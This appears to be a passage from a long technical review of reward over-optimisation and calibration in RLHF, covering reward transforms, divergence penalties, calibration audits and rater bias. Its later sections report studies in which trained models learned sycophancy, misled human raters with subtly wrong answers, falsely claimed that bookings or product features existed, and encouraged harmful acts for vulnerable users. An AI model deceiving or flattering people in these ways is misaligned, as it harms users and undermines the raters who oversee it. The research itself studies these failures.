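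They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on about 33,000 prompts with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, supplied the judgements in place of people. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the starting policy and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
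|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score standardised by its running mean and spread | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score from an averaged reward model | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled to its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score made the policy useless. In one case, when asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, it praised Caribbean beaches at length without giving any prices.

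It is less clear how much of PAR's advantage comes from the shape of its curve. Rescaling the score by its minimum and maximum did almost as well, although that transformation is linear at any given moment. In the ideal case, it only strengthens the penalty, which had the same weak coefficient of 0.005 for every method. Fu and colleagues also found that strengthening the penalty on the raw score raised the win rate, as did lowering the cap on the score. Much of the improvement may therefore come from making the rewards smaller relative to the penalty. The curve seems to have mattered more in longer training. During a second pass through the data, the win rate fell for the rescaled score but remained high for PAR.

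Fu and colleagues also suggest that bounded rewards help by keeping PPO's critic stable. The critic is a second network trained to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. Consistent with this, PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic and compares several responses to the same prompt. But that could also be because GRPO divides the rewards by their spread within the group, which can undo the flattening. It then treats a pair of responses with rewards of 0.98 and 0.99 the same as a pair with rewards of 0.3 and 0.7. If all the responses in a group had the same reward, as on a step of an isotonic curve, they would still have no effect on training.

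Further experiments used four base models and another AI judge, GPT-5-nano. With PPO, training on the raw reward reduced Gemma 2 9B's win rate to zero, while training with PAR remained stable. With GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw reward and ended near 62% with PAR. With PAR too, the proxy score kept rising as quality fell. Qwen3 4B showed no lasting over-optimisation, and with GRPO the raw reward finished slightly ahead of PAR, with a win rate of 84% against 81%.

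Two of the authors also judged 200 responses from PAR training. One preferred the trained policy's response in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. This supports the claim that PAR improved on the starting policy. They did not judge policies trained on the raw reward, so the comparison between the two rewards depends entirely on AI judges.

The paper also reports that PAR did little to improve the best policy found during training. Its main benefit was keeping quality high for longer, which makes it easier to choose when to stop.

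The paper found that the reward model's estimated preference probability tracked the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3 up to about 0.8, but the relationship weakened above that. PAR's curve keeps rising past that point, so it still rewards higher scores that may not reflect better responses. A curve fitted to labels could flatten where the labels stop improving, if the sample contained enough labels.

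### Keeping the policy close to the base policy

A developer can also change the penalty instead of the reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that developers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want for familiar behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy that is positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy's.

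In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed made the cars it controlled block motorway entrances. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the cars on the slip roads could not move.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how bad such failures can be. Let P and T be the proxy and true rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. Then P − rT has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. The new policy can shift the average of such a quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the new policy's average of π′/π₀, minus 1. Rearranging gives

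average T ≥ (1/r) × (average P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the scores are normal and r is 0.71, choosing the better of two responses raises the true reward by at least 0.22 standard deviations, whatever form the proxy's errors take. The guaranteed gain falls to 0.11 for the best of 10 and disappears for n above 12. For the best of 100, the bound allows a loss of 3.5 standard deviations. With independent normal noise, the true reward would rise by 1.77, so the bound is very conservative.

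The same inequality limits how wrong a calibration can be under a new policy. If f is right on average for the base policy, its average residual under the new policy is at most the standard deviation of the residuals times √χ². In the opening case, human ratings vary around the curve with a standard deviation of about 1.4. A trained policy with a χ² of 1/3, as for best-of-2, could therefore have an average rating up to 0.8 points away from its calibrated score.

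The theorem suggests penalising √χ² instead of KL divergence. The two penalties differ most for responses that the base policy almost never produces. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy raised the probability of such responses from one in 10¹⁵ to one in 10,000, with a KL divergence of only 0.0024 nats. The χ² divergence is about 10 million, so a penalty on √χ² would penalise the same change heavily.

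In their language-model experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model, rather than human judgements, as the true reward. The table shows the median over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but the gains over the base policy were small. The difference between the penalties, 0.13, was also small compared with the standard deviation across KL runs, 0.27. Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, so a developer would have to pay for labels to do the same.

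Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model directly on the larger reward model, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. In any experiment that uses a reward model in place of people, a policy could therefore score well on that model and still write poor responses.

### Training on a calibrated reward

The log-sigmoid and PAR curves flatten at the top, like a calibration curve, but their shape comes from a formula rather than from labels, so training with them does not test calibration. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no training run that used an isotonically calibrated reward. Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression to evaluate policies, not to train them.

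The closest case is Agnihotri and Kapoor's mathematics experiment, described earlier. Their Platt-scaled curve had no completely flat section, and the KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.001). With that penalty, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of an answer rated 0.72 over one rated 0.70 by e²⁰, or almost 500 million. The 100-step run almost certainly stopped far short of that policy, so it did not test heavy optimisation.

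A direct test would be to train copies of one policy on raw scores, a straight-line calibration and an isotonic calibration, and have people compare the results at equal KL divergence. The straight-line version is needed as a control because it changes only the effective strength of the KL penalty. If the isotonic version did better than the straight-line version at the same divergence, the improvement would more plausibly come from the shape of its curve.

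## How can failure be detected and the calibration renewed?

The most direct way to find out whether a calibration holds for a new policy is to label some of that policy's responses. Landesberg and Narayan turn this into a routine check, the transport audit, and suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. It has five steps:

1. Generate fresh responses from the target policy and score them with the same judge.
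2. Collect reference labels for a random subset.
3. Calculate each labelled response's residual, leaving f unchanged.
4. Use a one-sample t-test to check whether the average residual differs from zero.
5. If it does not, go on using f. If it does, refit f with labels from the target policy, or withhold that policy's calibrated average.

Suppose 200 labelled responses have an average label of 0.70 and an average calibrated score of 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1. The residuals (label minus score) then average −0.05. If their standard deviation is 0.2, that average has a standard error of 0.2/√200 = 0.014. If the calibration were still accurate on average, a residual average at least that far from zero would occur in about one audit in 2,000, so the calibration fails the audit.

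The developer could subtract 0.05 from the calibrated average. Landesberg and Narayan mention this correction but recommend withholding the estimate by default, because the correction repairs only the average and leaves f wrong for individual responses. It still works well for reporting an average. It is the residual correction from prediction-powered inference, so a developer who has run an audit can apply it whether the calibration passes or fails. Passing matters more when the developer later uses f without new labels, such as to choose between responses or to score next month's output.

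### Which policies failed

Landesberg and Narayan audited four policies on the Arena benchmark, using labels from GPT-5 instead of people. Because each test can raise a false alarm, they divided the usual 5% threshold by four and failed a policy only if its p-value was below 1.25%. The copy with a different seed, the version with different instructions and the larger Llama model all passed. The deliberately unhelpful policy failed, with an average residual of −0.31.

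That failure was easy to detect. The policy was instructed to confuse and mislead the user, and ten labels would usually have been enough to detect the failure if the policy's residuals had a standard deviation of 0.2. Landesberg and Narayan withheld the policy's average but kept its place in the ranking, because it came last even with its inflated score.

In the programming experiment, where unit tests supplied the labels, GPT-4o-mini failed the audit when it judged its own programs. The average residual was −0.065, with a p-value of 0.006. The policy that wrote faulty programs on purpose also failed, with an average residual of −0.28.

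The two programming policies that passed were GPT-4o with different prompts. Their programs worked 87.2% and 87.4% of the time, almost the same as the base policy's 87.4%. In this experiment, calibration gave nearly every policy the base policy's average, so the audit in effect tested whether the new policy was as good as the base policy. Passing it is therefore no evidence that the calibrated score would change if quality did.

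### How small an error can an audit detect?

If the residuals have a standard deviation of σ and the developer collects m labels, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of

(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / √m.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The table gives the formula's results for residuals with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for the opening case, where human ratings out of 10 vary around the calibration curve with a standard deviation of 1.4.

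| Labels | Detectable error, scale of 0 to 1 | Detectable error, ratings out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 780 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Halving the smallest error an audit can detect takes four times as many labels. Landesberg and Narayan set their default thresholds for studies that aim to detect differences of about 0.02 between policies. An audit of the size they suggest can therefore miss errors two to four times as large as the differences the developer wants to detect.

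Yes-or-no labels make this worse because they vary more. When 81% of programs work and the calibrated scores are nearly constant, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.39. An audit with 50 labels would then detect GPT-4o-mini's error of −0.065 only 21% of the time, and one with 200 labels would detect it 65% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 290 labels.

Auditing several policies also requires more labels for each one. With four policies, the stricter threshold changes the 1.96 in the formula to 2.50, so the developer needs 42% more labels per policy to detect the same error.

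The curve f is an estimate. If the developer fitted it to 250 labels, its average could easily be off by 0.013 even for the base policy, and a very large audit would detect that error. Landesberg and Narayan recommend refitting f without each group of calibration labels in turn and including the resulting variation in the test. This is right for testing whether the relation between score and label has changed, but the developer should treat f as fixed when testing whether this particular f is accurate enough to use.

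### Why a pass is weak evidence

An audit with few labels passes most policies. If the calibrated average is 0.04 too high and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit with 50 labels still passes the policy 71% of the time. A developer could therefore get a pass by collecting fewer labels.

An equivalence test removes this incentive by treating the calibration as inaccurate until the labels show that it is accurate enough. Regulators use such tests to decide whether a generic drug is close enough to the original. The developer chooses the largest acceptable error, say 0.04, and reuses f only if the 90% confidence interval for the average residual lies between −0.04 and 0.04. With 50 labels, the interval extends 0.047 either side of the estimate, so no policy could pass. With about 210 labels, a policy whose true error is zero would pass 80% of the time. For an acceptable error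 of 0.02, the same pass rate requires about 860 labels.

The average residual can be exactly zero because errors cancel. Suppose f overrates the top fifth of a policy's responses by 0.2 and underrates the rest by 0.05. The average residual is 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0, so the policy's calibrated average is correct. But a developer who keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt will select mostly from the overrated fifth.

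Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the responses into tenths by score and checking the residuals in each. With 200 labels, each tenth would contain only 20. After allowing for ten tests, the developer could reliably detect an error in any one tenth only if it were at least 0.16. Two or three groups, fixed in advance, are more useful. In the example, a random sample of 200 labels would include about 40 from the top fifth, and their average residual of −0.2 would be more than six standard errors from zero.

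Some errors cancel out among answers with the same score. In the earlier example of a judge that favours long answers, if half of the answers at each score are long, the residuals at each score will average zero. The developer has to group the residuals by length to see the problem. Landesberg and Narayan also recommend separate audits for groups of users when fairness is a concern.

High-scoring outputs need extra labels because optimisation moves the policy towards them. A random sample of 200 labels includes about 20 from the top tenth of scores, enough to detect an error of 0.13 there. If the developer instead takes 100 labels from the top tenth and 100 from the rest, the smallest detectable error in the top tenth falls to 0.06. To estimate the overall average, the developer must then weight the top tenth by 0.1 and the rest by 0.9, and the smallest detectable overall error rises from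 0.040 to 0.051.

### Checks that need no new labels

The developer can measure what share of the target policy's scores lie outside the range of the calibration sample. If more than 5% do, and the calibration curve is flat at its ends, Landesberg and Narayan withhold the policy's average but still report its rank, with bounds on how good or bad the policy could be. In the earlier example of a policy trained to a KL divergence of 10 nats, about 95% of responses scored above the typical range of 250 labels, so the policy would fail this check.

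The developer can also keep a fixed set of old responses and have the judge rescore them periodically. If their ranking by score changes, the judge has changed.

Neither check would catch a policy that replaced sound answers scoring 9 with flattering ones that also scored 9. The scores would stay in range and the judge would be the same, so only labels could reveal the difference.

### Auditing during training

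Auditing every checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten checkpoints and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% if the tests are independent. Dividing the threshold by ten keeps that chance below 5%, but detecting an error of 0.04 then takes about 340 labels per checkpoint (3,400 in all) instead of 200.

Testing repeatedly as labels arrive has a similar effect. If the developer applies an ordinary test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate is about 19%. A confidence sequence avoids this by giving intervals that are valid at every sample size at once. For roughly normal residuals with a known standard deviation σ, one version extends on either side of the average by

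σ × √((m + r) × log((m + r) / (0.0025 × r))) / m,

where 0.0025 is the square of the 5% error rate and r is a constant that the developer fixes in advance. With σ = 0.2 and r = 25, the interval extends 0.30 either side after 10 labels and 0.043 after 200. An ordinary interval extends 0.028 after 200 labels, so the price of looking at any time is an interval about one and a half times as wide. In return, the developer can stop as soon as a failure is clear. An average residual of −0.31 would be outside the range of chance after about ten labels.

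A confidence sequence applies to one policy, but training changes the policy between audits. Pooling small audits from successive checkpoints can reveal a persistent error without a large audit at each one. If the average residual is −0.04 throughout, 20 labels at each of ten checkpoints give 200 in total, enough for an 80% chance of detecting the error. If the calibration fails only at the last two checkpoints, however, the eight earlier ones will pull the pooled average toward zero and make the failure harder to detect.

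Landesberg and Narayan suggest monitoring residuals with a cumulative sum, which reduces this dilution. At each checkpoint, the developer takes the amount by which f overrated the responses, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero whenever it is negative. With an allowance of 0.02, average residuals of 0.00, −0.01, −0.06 and −0.07 give totals of 0, 0, 0.04 and 0.09. The developer sets the alarm level in advance by simulating how often the total would reach it by chance alone.

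### Why refitting restarts the problem

When an audit fails, the developer can refit f to labels from the new policy. The refitted curve describes that policy, which becomes the base policy. If the developer then trains on the refitted score, this produces another target policy, which needs another audit.

Refitting also cannot separate good and bad responses that have the same score. In the earlier example of sound and flattering answers that both scored 9, refitting after training lowers f(9) from 7.4 to 6.5, which corrects the forecast. But it lowers the reward for sound answers as much as for flattering ones, so training on the new f still does not favour the sound ones. To favour them, the developer has to add a feature that distinguishes the two kinds of answer, or retrain the reward model.

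### Retraining the reward model on fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trace the approach to a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, which used it because reward models were poorly calibrated at high scores, where data were scarce.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of people, chose the better one. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model on these choices and optimised a policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the proxies had 70 million. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that experimenters make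 the gold model much larger than the proxies to imitate real training, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

After one round, optimising the policy beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats pushed the gold score below zero. After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive at high divergences in every variant that restarted the policy from its original version each round.

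Fresh labels helped even without a larger training set. One variant trained each reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, yet its policy did much better in the fourth round than in the first. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The pooled set had 4,000 comparisons by the end, so its advantage comes at least partly from quantity. Wolf and colleagues did not test training a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, which would have shown how much of the pooled result depended on freshness.

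Averaging the reward models from different rounds, or their parameters, did no better overall than using the latest model. With larger proxies (160 million parameters), some ways of combining reward models did almost as well as pooling the data.

The gains became smaller after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, but the average scores alone did not show this. An audit of the average residual could miss the same kind of problem.

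The policy each round started from also mattered. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had fresh data. Starting from a policy between the original and latest ones gave steady improvement on average, but did not repair the worst runs. A developer who detects a failure should therefore usually return to an earlier checkpoint as well as refit the calibration.

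### Stopping before the true reward can fall

A developer can also stop training before failure occurs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule for small simulated environments, such as grids in which an agent moves from square to square.

The vector η records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. A reward function is another vector, R, which lists the reward for each action in each state. The policy's expected total reward is the product η · R.

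The developer does not know the true reward, but assumes that its vector lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. (Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle after removing the parts of the vectors that cannot affect how policies rank.) Each training step moves η in some direction. If that direction is within 90° − θ of the proxy, it is within 90° of the true reward, so the step cannot lower the true reward. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

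gain in proxy reward / distance that η moves < sin θ × length of the proxy vector.

For example, if θ is 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops when a step would gain less than half as much proxy reward as a step of the same length along the proxy vector.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in settings where they had constructed both the proxy and the true reward. Without the rule, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but using it lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. These losses occurred because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any reward within the angle θ of the proxy might fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising, as it would have in most of these experiments. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

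The guarantee holds only if θ is at least as large as the real angle. If the developer sets it too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. The theorem that this is the best stopping point for the worst possible true reward also assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each training step gains less proxy reward per unit of distance than the one before. Without diminishing returns, the rule still prevents a fall in true reward but may stop at a worse point than necessary.

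The developer must also calculate η. For a language model, η has an entry for every possible next token after every possible piece of text, so the developer can only approximate it from samples. Estimating θ is harder still. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgements of the true reward, but labels on the base policy's responses provide little information about the rare responses that optimisation may favour.

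### Buying labels or stopping sooner

Limiting optimisation needs few labels but gives up some quality. The loss can be estimated from the formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted to their gold scores, which again came from a reward model standing in for people. By these formulas, a developer who stops at a quarter of the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks still gets 75% of the maximum gain with best-of-n sampling and 85% with reinforcement learning. At four times the peak's divergence, the developer loses the whole gain with best-of-n and 39% of it with reinforcement learning. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore risks less by stopping too early than too late.

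Renewing the calibration allows further optimisation but requires new labels each time. The table compares four plans at $40 a case, which is what the specialist panels in Johannesburg cost, and assumes that a comparison costs the same.

| Plan | New labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop early and audit the final policy | 200 | $8,000 |
| Four rounds, using 250 labels each time to audit and then refit f | 1,000 | $40,000 |
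| Audit ten checkpoints without refitting | 3,400 | $136,000 |
| Four rounds of retraining the reward model, as in Wolf and colleagues | 4,000 | $160,000 |

At these prices, stopping early and auditing once is the sensible default. The other plans cost 5 to 20 times as much, and the extra money may buy the last quarter of the gain. If labels cost a dollar each, retraining the reward model for two or three rounds becomes attractive, because it can raise the peak as well as locate it. Refitting f costs less than retraining but mainly improves the forecast.

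Karwowski and colleagues outline a way to combine the two approaches. The developer trains until the stopping rule applies, and only then collects true rewards, uses them to improve the proxy and reduce θ, and resumes training. The researchers prove that this reaches the best policy if the successive values of θ remain valid and shrink to zero, but they did not test it. A rough version for language models would be to train until 5% of responses score above the calibration sample's range, then collect labels for the current policy's responses, with extra labels at the highest scores, before training resumes.

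## What if the human judgements misstate welfare?

Fresh labels can show that a calibration no longer predicts people's ratings. They cannot show whether the ratings themselves are wrong about welfare. To separate the two problems, we can write each label as

Y = W + b + u,

where W is how well the response actually served people, expressed on the rating scale. The bias, b, is the amount by which raters of this kind would overrate the response on average, and u is the random error of one rater on one occasion. Averaging over the responses with a given proxy score gives

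E[Y|S] = E[W|S] + E[b|S] + E[u|S].

If u averages zero at every score, the last term is zero and a perfect calibration recovers E[W|S] + E[b|S]. Random rater error makes the fitted curve less precise. More labels reduce that imprecision but not the bias, so they give the developer a more precise estimate of E[W|S] + E[b|S], not of E[W|S].

An audit doesn't reveal b either. It calculates Y − f(S), and both terms contain b because the developer fitted f to the same kind of label. Landesberg and Narayan call the reference label the "oracle" and treat it as correct in their audit.

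Suppose a judge gives 9 to both sound and flattering answers. Sound answers have a welfare of 7 and flattering ones 6, but raters give both 7, so f(9) = 7. If training raises the share of flattering answers from 20% to 80%, average welfare falls from 6.8 to 6.2, but the average residual is still zero and the policy should pass an audit of any size. If raters instead gave the flattering answers 7.5, f(9) would be 7.1 and the trained policy's ratings would average 7.4. The audit would then detect a change, but the developer would conclude that the policy was better than predicted.

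As with errors in the calibration, b distorts a comparison between policies only if its average differs between them.

### Immediate and considered preferences

People's reactions in the moment can differ from what they want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare users of online platforms to a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips and hopes the host won't refill it. A host who went only by how much the guest ate would refill the bowl.

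In their basic model, a user looks at items one after another. Each costs 1 in time that the user could have spent elsewhere, and is worth v on average until the user has seen enough. After each item, the user's considered self wants to go on with probability q. But with probability p, the item triggers an impulse to look at the next one regardless. An average session then contains 1/(1 − q) items that the user wanted and p/(1 − p) that the user did not, so the net benefit is

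(v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

The table takes v = 1.5 and compares two ways of making sessions longer.

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More compulsive | 2/3 | 4/5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| More satisfying | 1/2 | 5/6 | 7 | 2.0 |

A developer who used session length as the label could not tell the two changes apart. If p rose to 3/4, the net benefit would be −0.5, and a user who foresaw this would stop visiting.

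Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that the gap between engagement and stated preference on Twitter depended on the kind of content. For each of 806 users, they collected the ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They then asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

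Quality ratings of chatbots can have a similar bias. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on personal conflicts. In one, 804 people read a reply to a hypothetical dilemma, and in the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants who received sycophantic replies rated them about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. These participants were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% in the hypothetical case and 10% in the real one, and more convinced they had been right.

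These are intentions that people reported immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. But people seem to act on such conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 study whose participants reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

### The GPT-4o update

A bias can survive testing when training and testing rely on the same kind of label, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, which was trained with a reward for users' clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before launch, the company tested the new model on a small number of users and looked at their clicks, choices in side-by-side comparisons and usage. Those results were good, as were most of the automatic evaluations, but none of the pre-launch evaluations specifically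 tracked sycophancy.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had reacted well to it, and finished the rollout on 25 April. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong.

If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a test based on clicks will favour a model that has learned to flatter. The experts' impressions were less precise, but they were a different kind of judgement and wouldn't necessarily have the same bias. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. It also promised in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

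*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in user ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Thumbs-up made up a higher share of ratings for conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users, for instance by distorting their beliefs, than for conversations in general. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and the data cannot show how the same users would have rated a better reply.

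### Raters who err more after training

Even when raters try to be accurate, training a model can make their errors more frequent. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks with known answers. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages, using reward models based on human judgements. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it when each program passed its two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that raters relied on simple tests.

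Then 35 people with experience of reading tasks had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong output.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
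| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct output barely changed. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote, and its code was harder to read. Models trained on true correctness misled raters far less often, so the flawed reward was probably responsible.

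Because b, in the notation above, grew during training, a developer who measured the raters' error rates beforehand and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction would be misled. Before training, raters rejected about 70% of wrong programs, so Youden's J was at most 0.70. The correction would make the 14.3-point rise in approval look like an improvement of at least 20 points in correctness.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users simulated by other language models. The model learned to respond to failures of its booking tool by claiming that the booking had succeeded or by talking the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence if the user would reward it for doing so.

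The model learned this behaviour even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, and it behaved appropriately with the rest. Using AI judges to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The simulation shows that a small minority of users can be enough for a model to learn such behaviour, but it doesn't establish how many real users would reward it.

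### Better labels and their costs

To measure b, the developer needs more trustworthy labels for some of the same responses. For example, they could collect careful judgements of 50 responses that already have quick ratings, and average the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, their average has a standard error of 0.14, so the check would detect a bias of 0.4 points 80% of the time. The responses should come from the current policy, because training can change b. The check measures bias only relative to the careful judgements.

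Time to deliberate is expensive. Wen and colleagues paid their question-answering raters $3 for a correct three-minute judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. At $3 for three minutes, a half-hour judgement would cost $30, so $7,500 would buy 2,500 three-minute judgements or 250 half-hour ones. If both kinds vary around the curve with a standard deviation of 1.4 and the half-hour judgements are unbiased, the 250 half-hour judgements give the smaller typical error whenever the three-minute ones are biased by more than about 0.08 points.

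Expert review can catch errors that users cannot notice, such as a wrong diagnosis or a failed booking. At the Johannesburg panels' price of $40 a case, it costs about the same as the half-hour judgement. But experts in medicine or law know little about whether advice suited a particular person's life.

Delayed ratings let users judge what happened instead of what they expected. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with shopping assistants. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, and only the assistant can see which products have it. The true utility is −1 if the customer buys a product without the feature and 0 if the customer buys nothing. If the customer buys a product with the feature, the utility is the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid.

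Liang and colleagues trained an assistant on ratings from a language model playing a customer. When the customer rated the assistant immediately, training raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero, and the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and utility both rose. They also report better utility and satisfaction in a study with people.

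A developer who uses real outcomes has to wait for them, and many users never reply. Suppose a policy serves 70% of users well, and 60% of those users answer a later survey, compared with 30% of the others. Then 82% of the replies will be favourable. Simulated outcomes avoid the wait but depend on how well the simulator predicts events.

Measures of later well-being are closer still to W. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. Its title gives the main finding. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) studied people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. It randomly assigned some to stop using AI assistants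 and measured loneliness, emotional state and well-being, with a follow-up two weeks after the main survey.

Such outcomes are measured for each person after many conversations, so a developer cannot fit f to them response by response. The developer can still use them to test whether policies with higher calibrated scores also leave people better off, but this takes large samples. With 350 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.21 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 with the same probability would take nearly 1,600 people per group.

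Having several people rate each response reduces u, but it is usually a poor use of money. If k people rate each response and the developer buys N ratings in all, the variance of the average is

(k × v + σ²) / N,

where v is the variance of W + b around the curve and σ² is the variance of u. This is lowest at k = 1. With 250 ratings and v = σ² = 1, rating 250 responses once gives a standard error of 0.09, while rating 50 responses five times gives 0.15.

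The number of different raters matters more than the number of responses each one rates, because some people are consistently harsher than others. If their average severity varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, using only five raters adds an error of about 0.22, however many responses each one rates. Using 50 raters reduces that error to about 0.07, but adding raters doesn't remove a bias they all share.

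### What an average hides

Suppose 70% of users would rate a blunt style 8 and the other 30% would rate it 3. The average is 6.5, so f gives the blunt style the same value as a milder style that everyone rates 6.5. The average also depends on who does the rating. If 90% of the raters came from the group that likes bluntness, the blunt style would average 7.5. Developers can detect such disagreement by collecting several ratings for each response in a subset, and they can report results for each group separately if they include the user's group as a feature X. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI similarly said that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

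Harm to a small group can be hard to see in an average. A policy like Williams and colleagues' might lower welfare by 5 points for 2% of users, which would reduce the overall average by only 0.1. A random sample of 250 responses would include about five to those users. Even if experts judged all 250 correctly, an audit of the average could reliably detect only errors of about 0.25 or more. To detect the harm, the developer would have to sample vulnerable users separately, which requires knowing who they are.

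Responses also affect people who never rate them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the other person in the conflict didn't rate the responses' quality, and the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. Asking users for considered preferences doesn't necessarily help. When Milli and colleagues reranked tweets by what users said they wanted, hostility towards the reader's own political side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

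In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model in which maximising a proxy drives everything it omits to its lowest possible value. Let x be the user's welfare and y another person's, where neither can fall below zero and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If both start at 3, a developer who maximises x alone ends with x = 4.25 and y = 0, so total welfare falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, although the other person's welfare still falls to zero. Whether maximising the proxy lowers the total therefore depends on the starting point and on how far the omitted part can fall.

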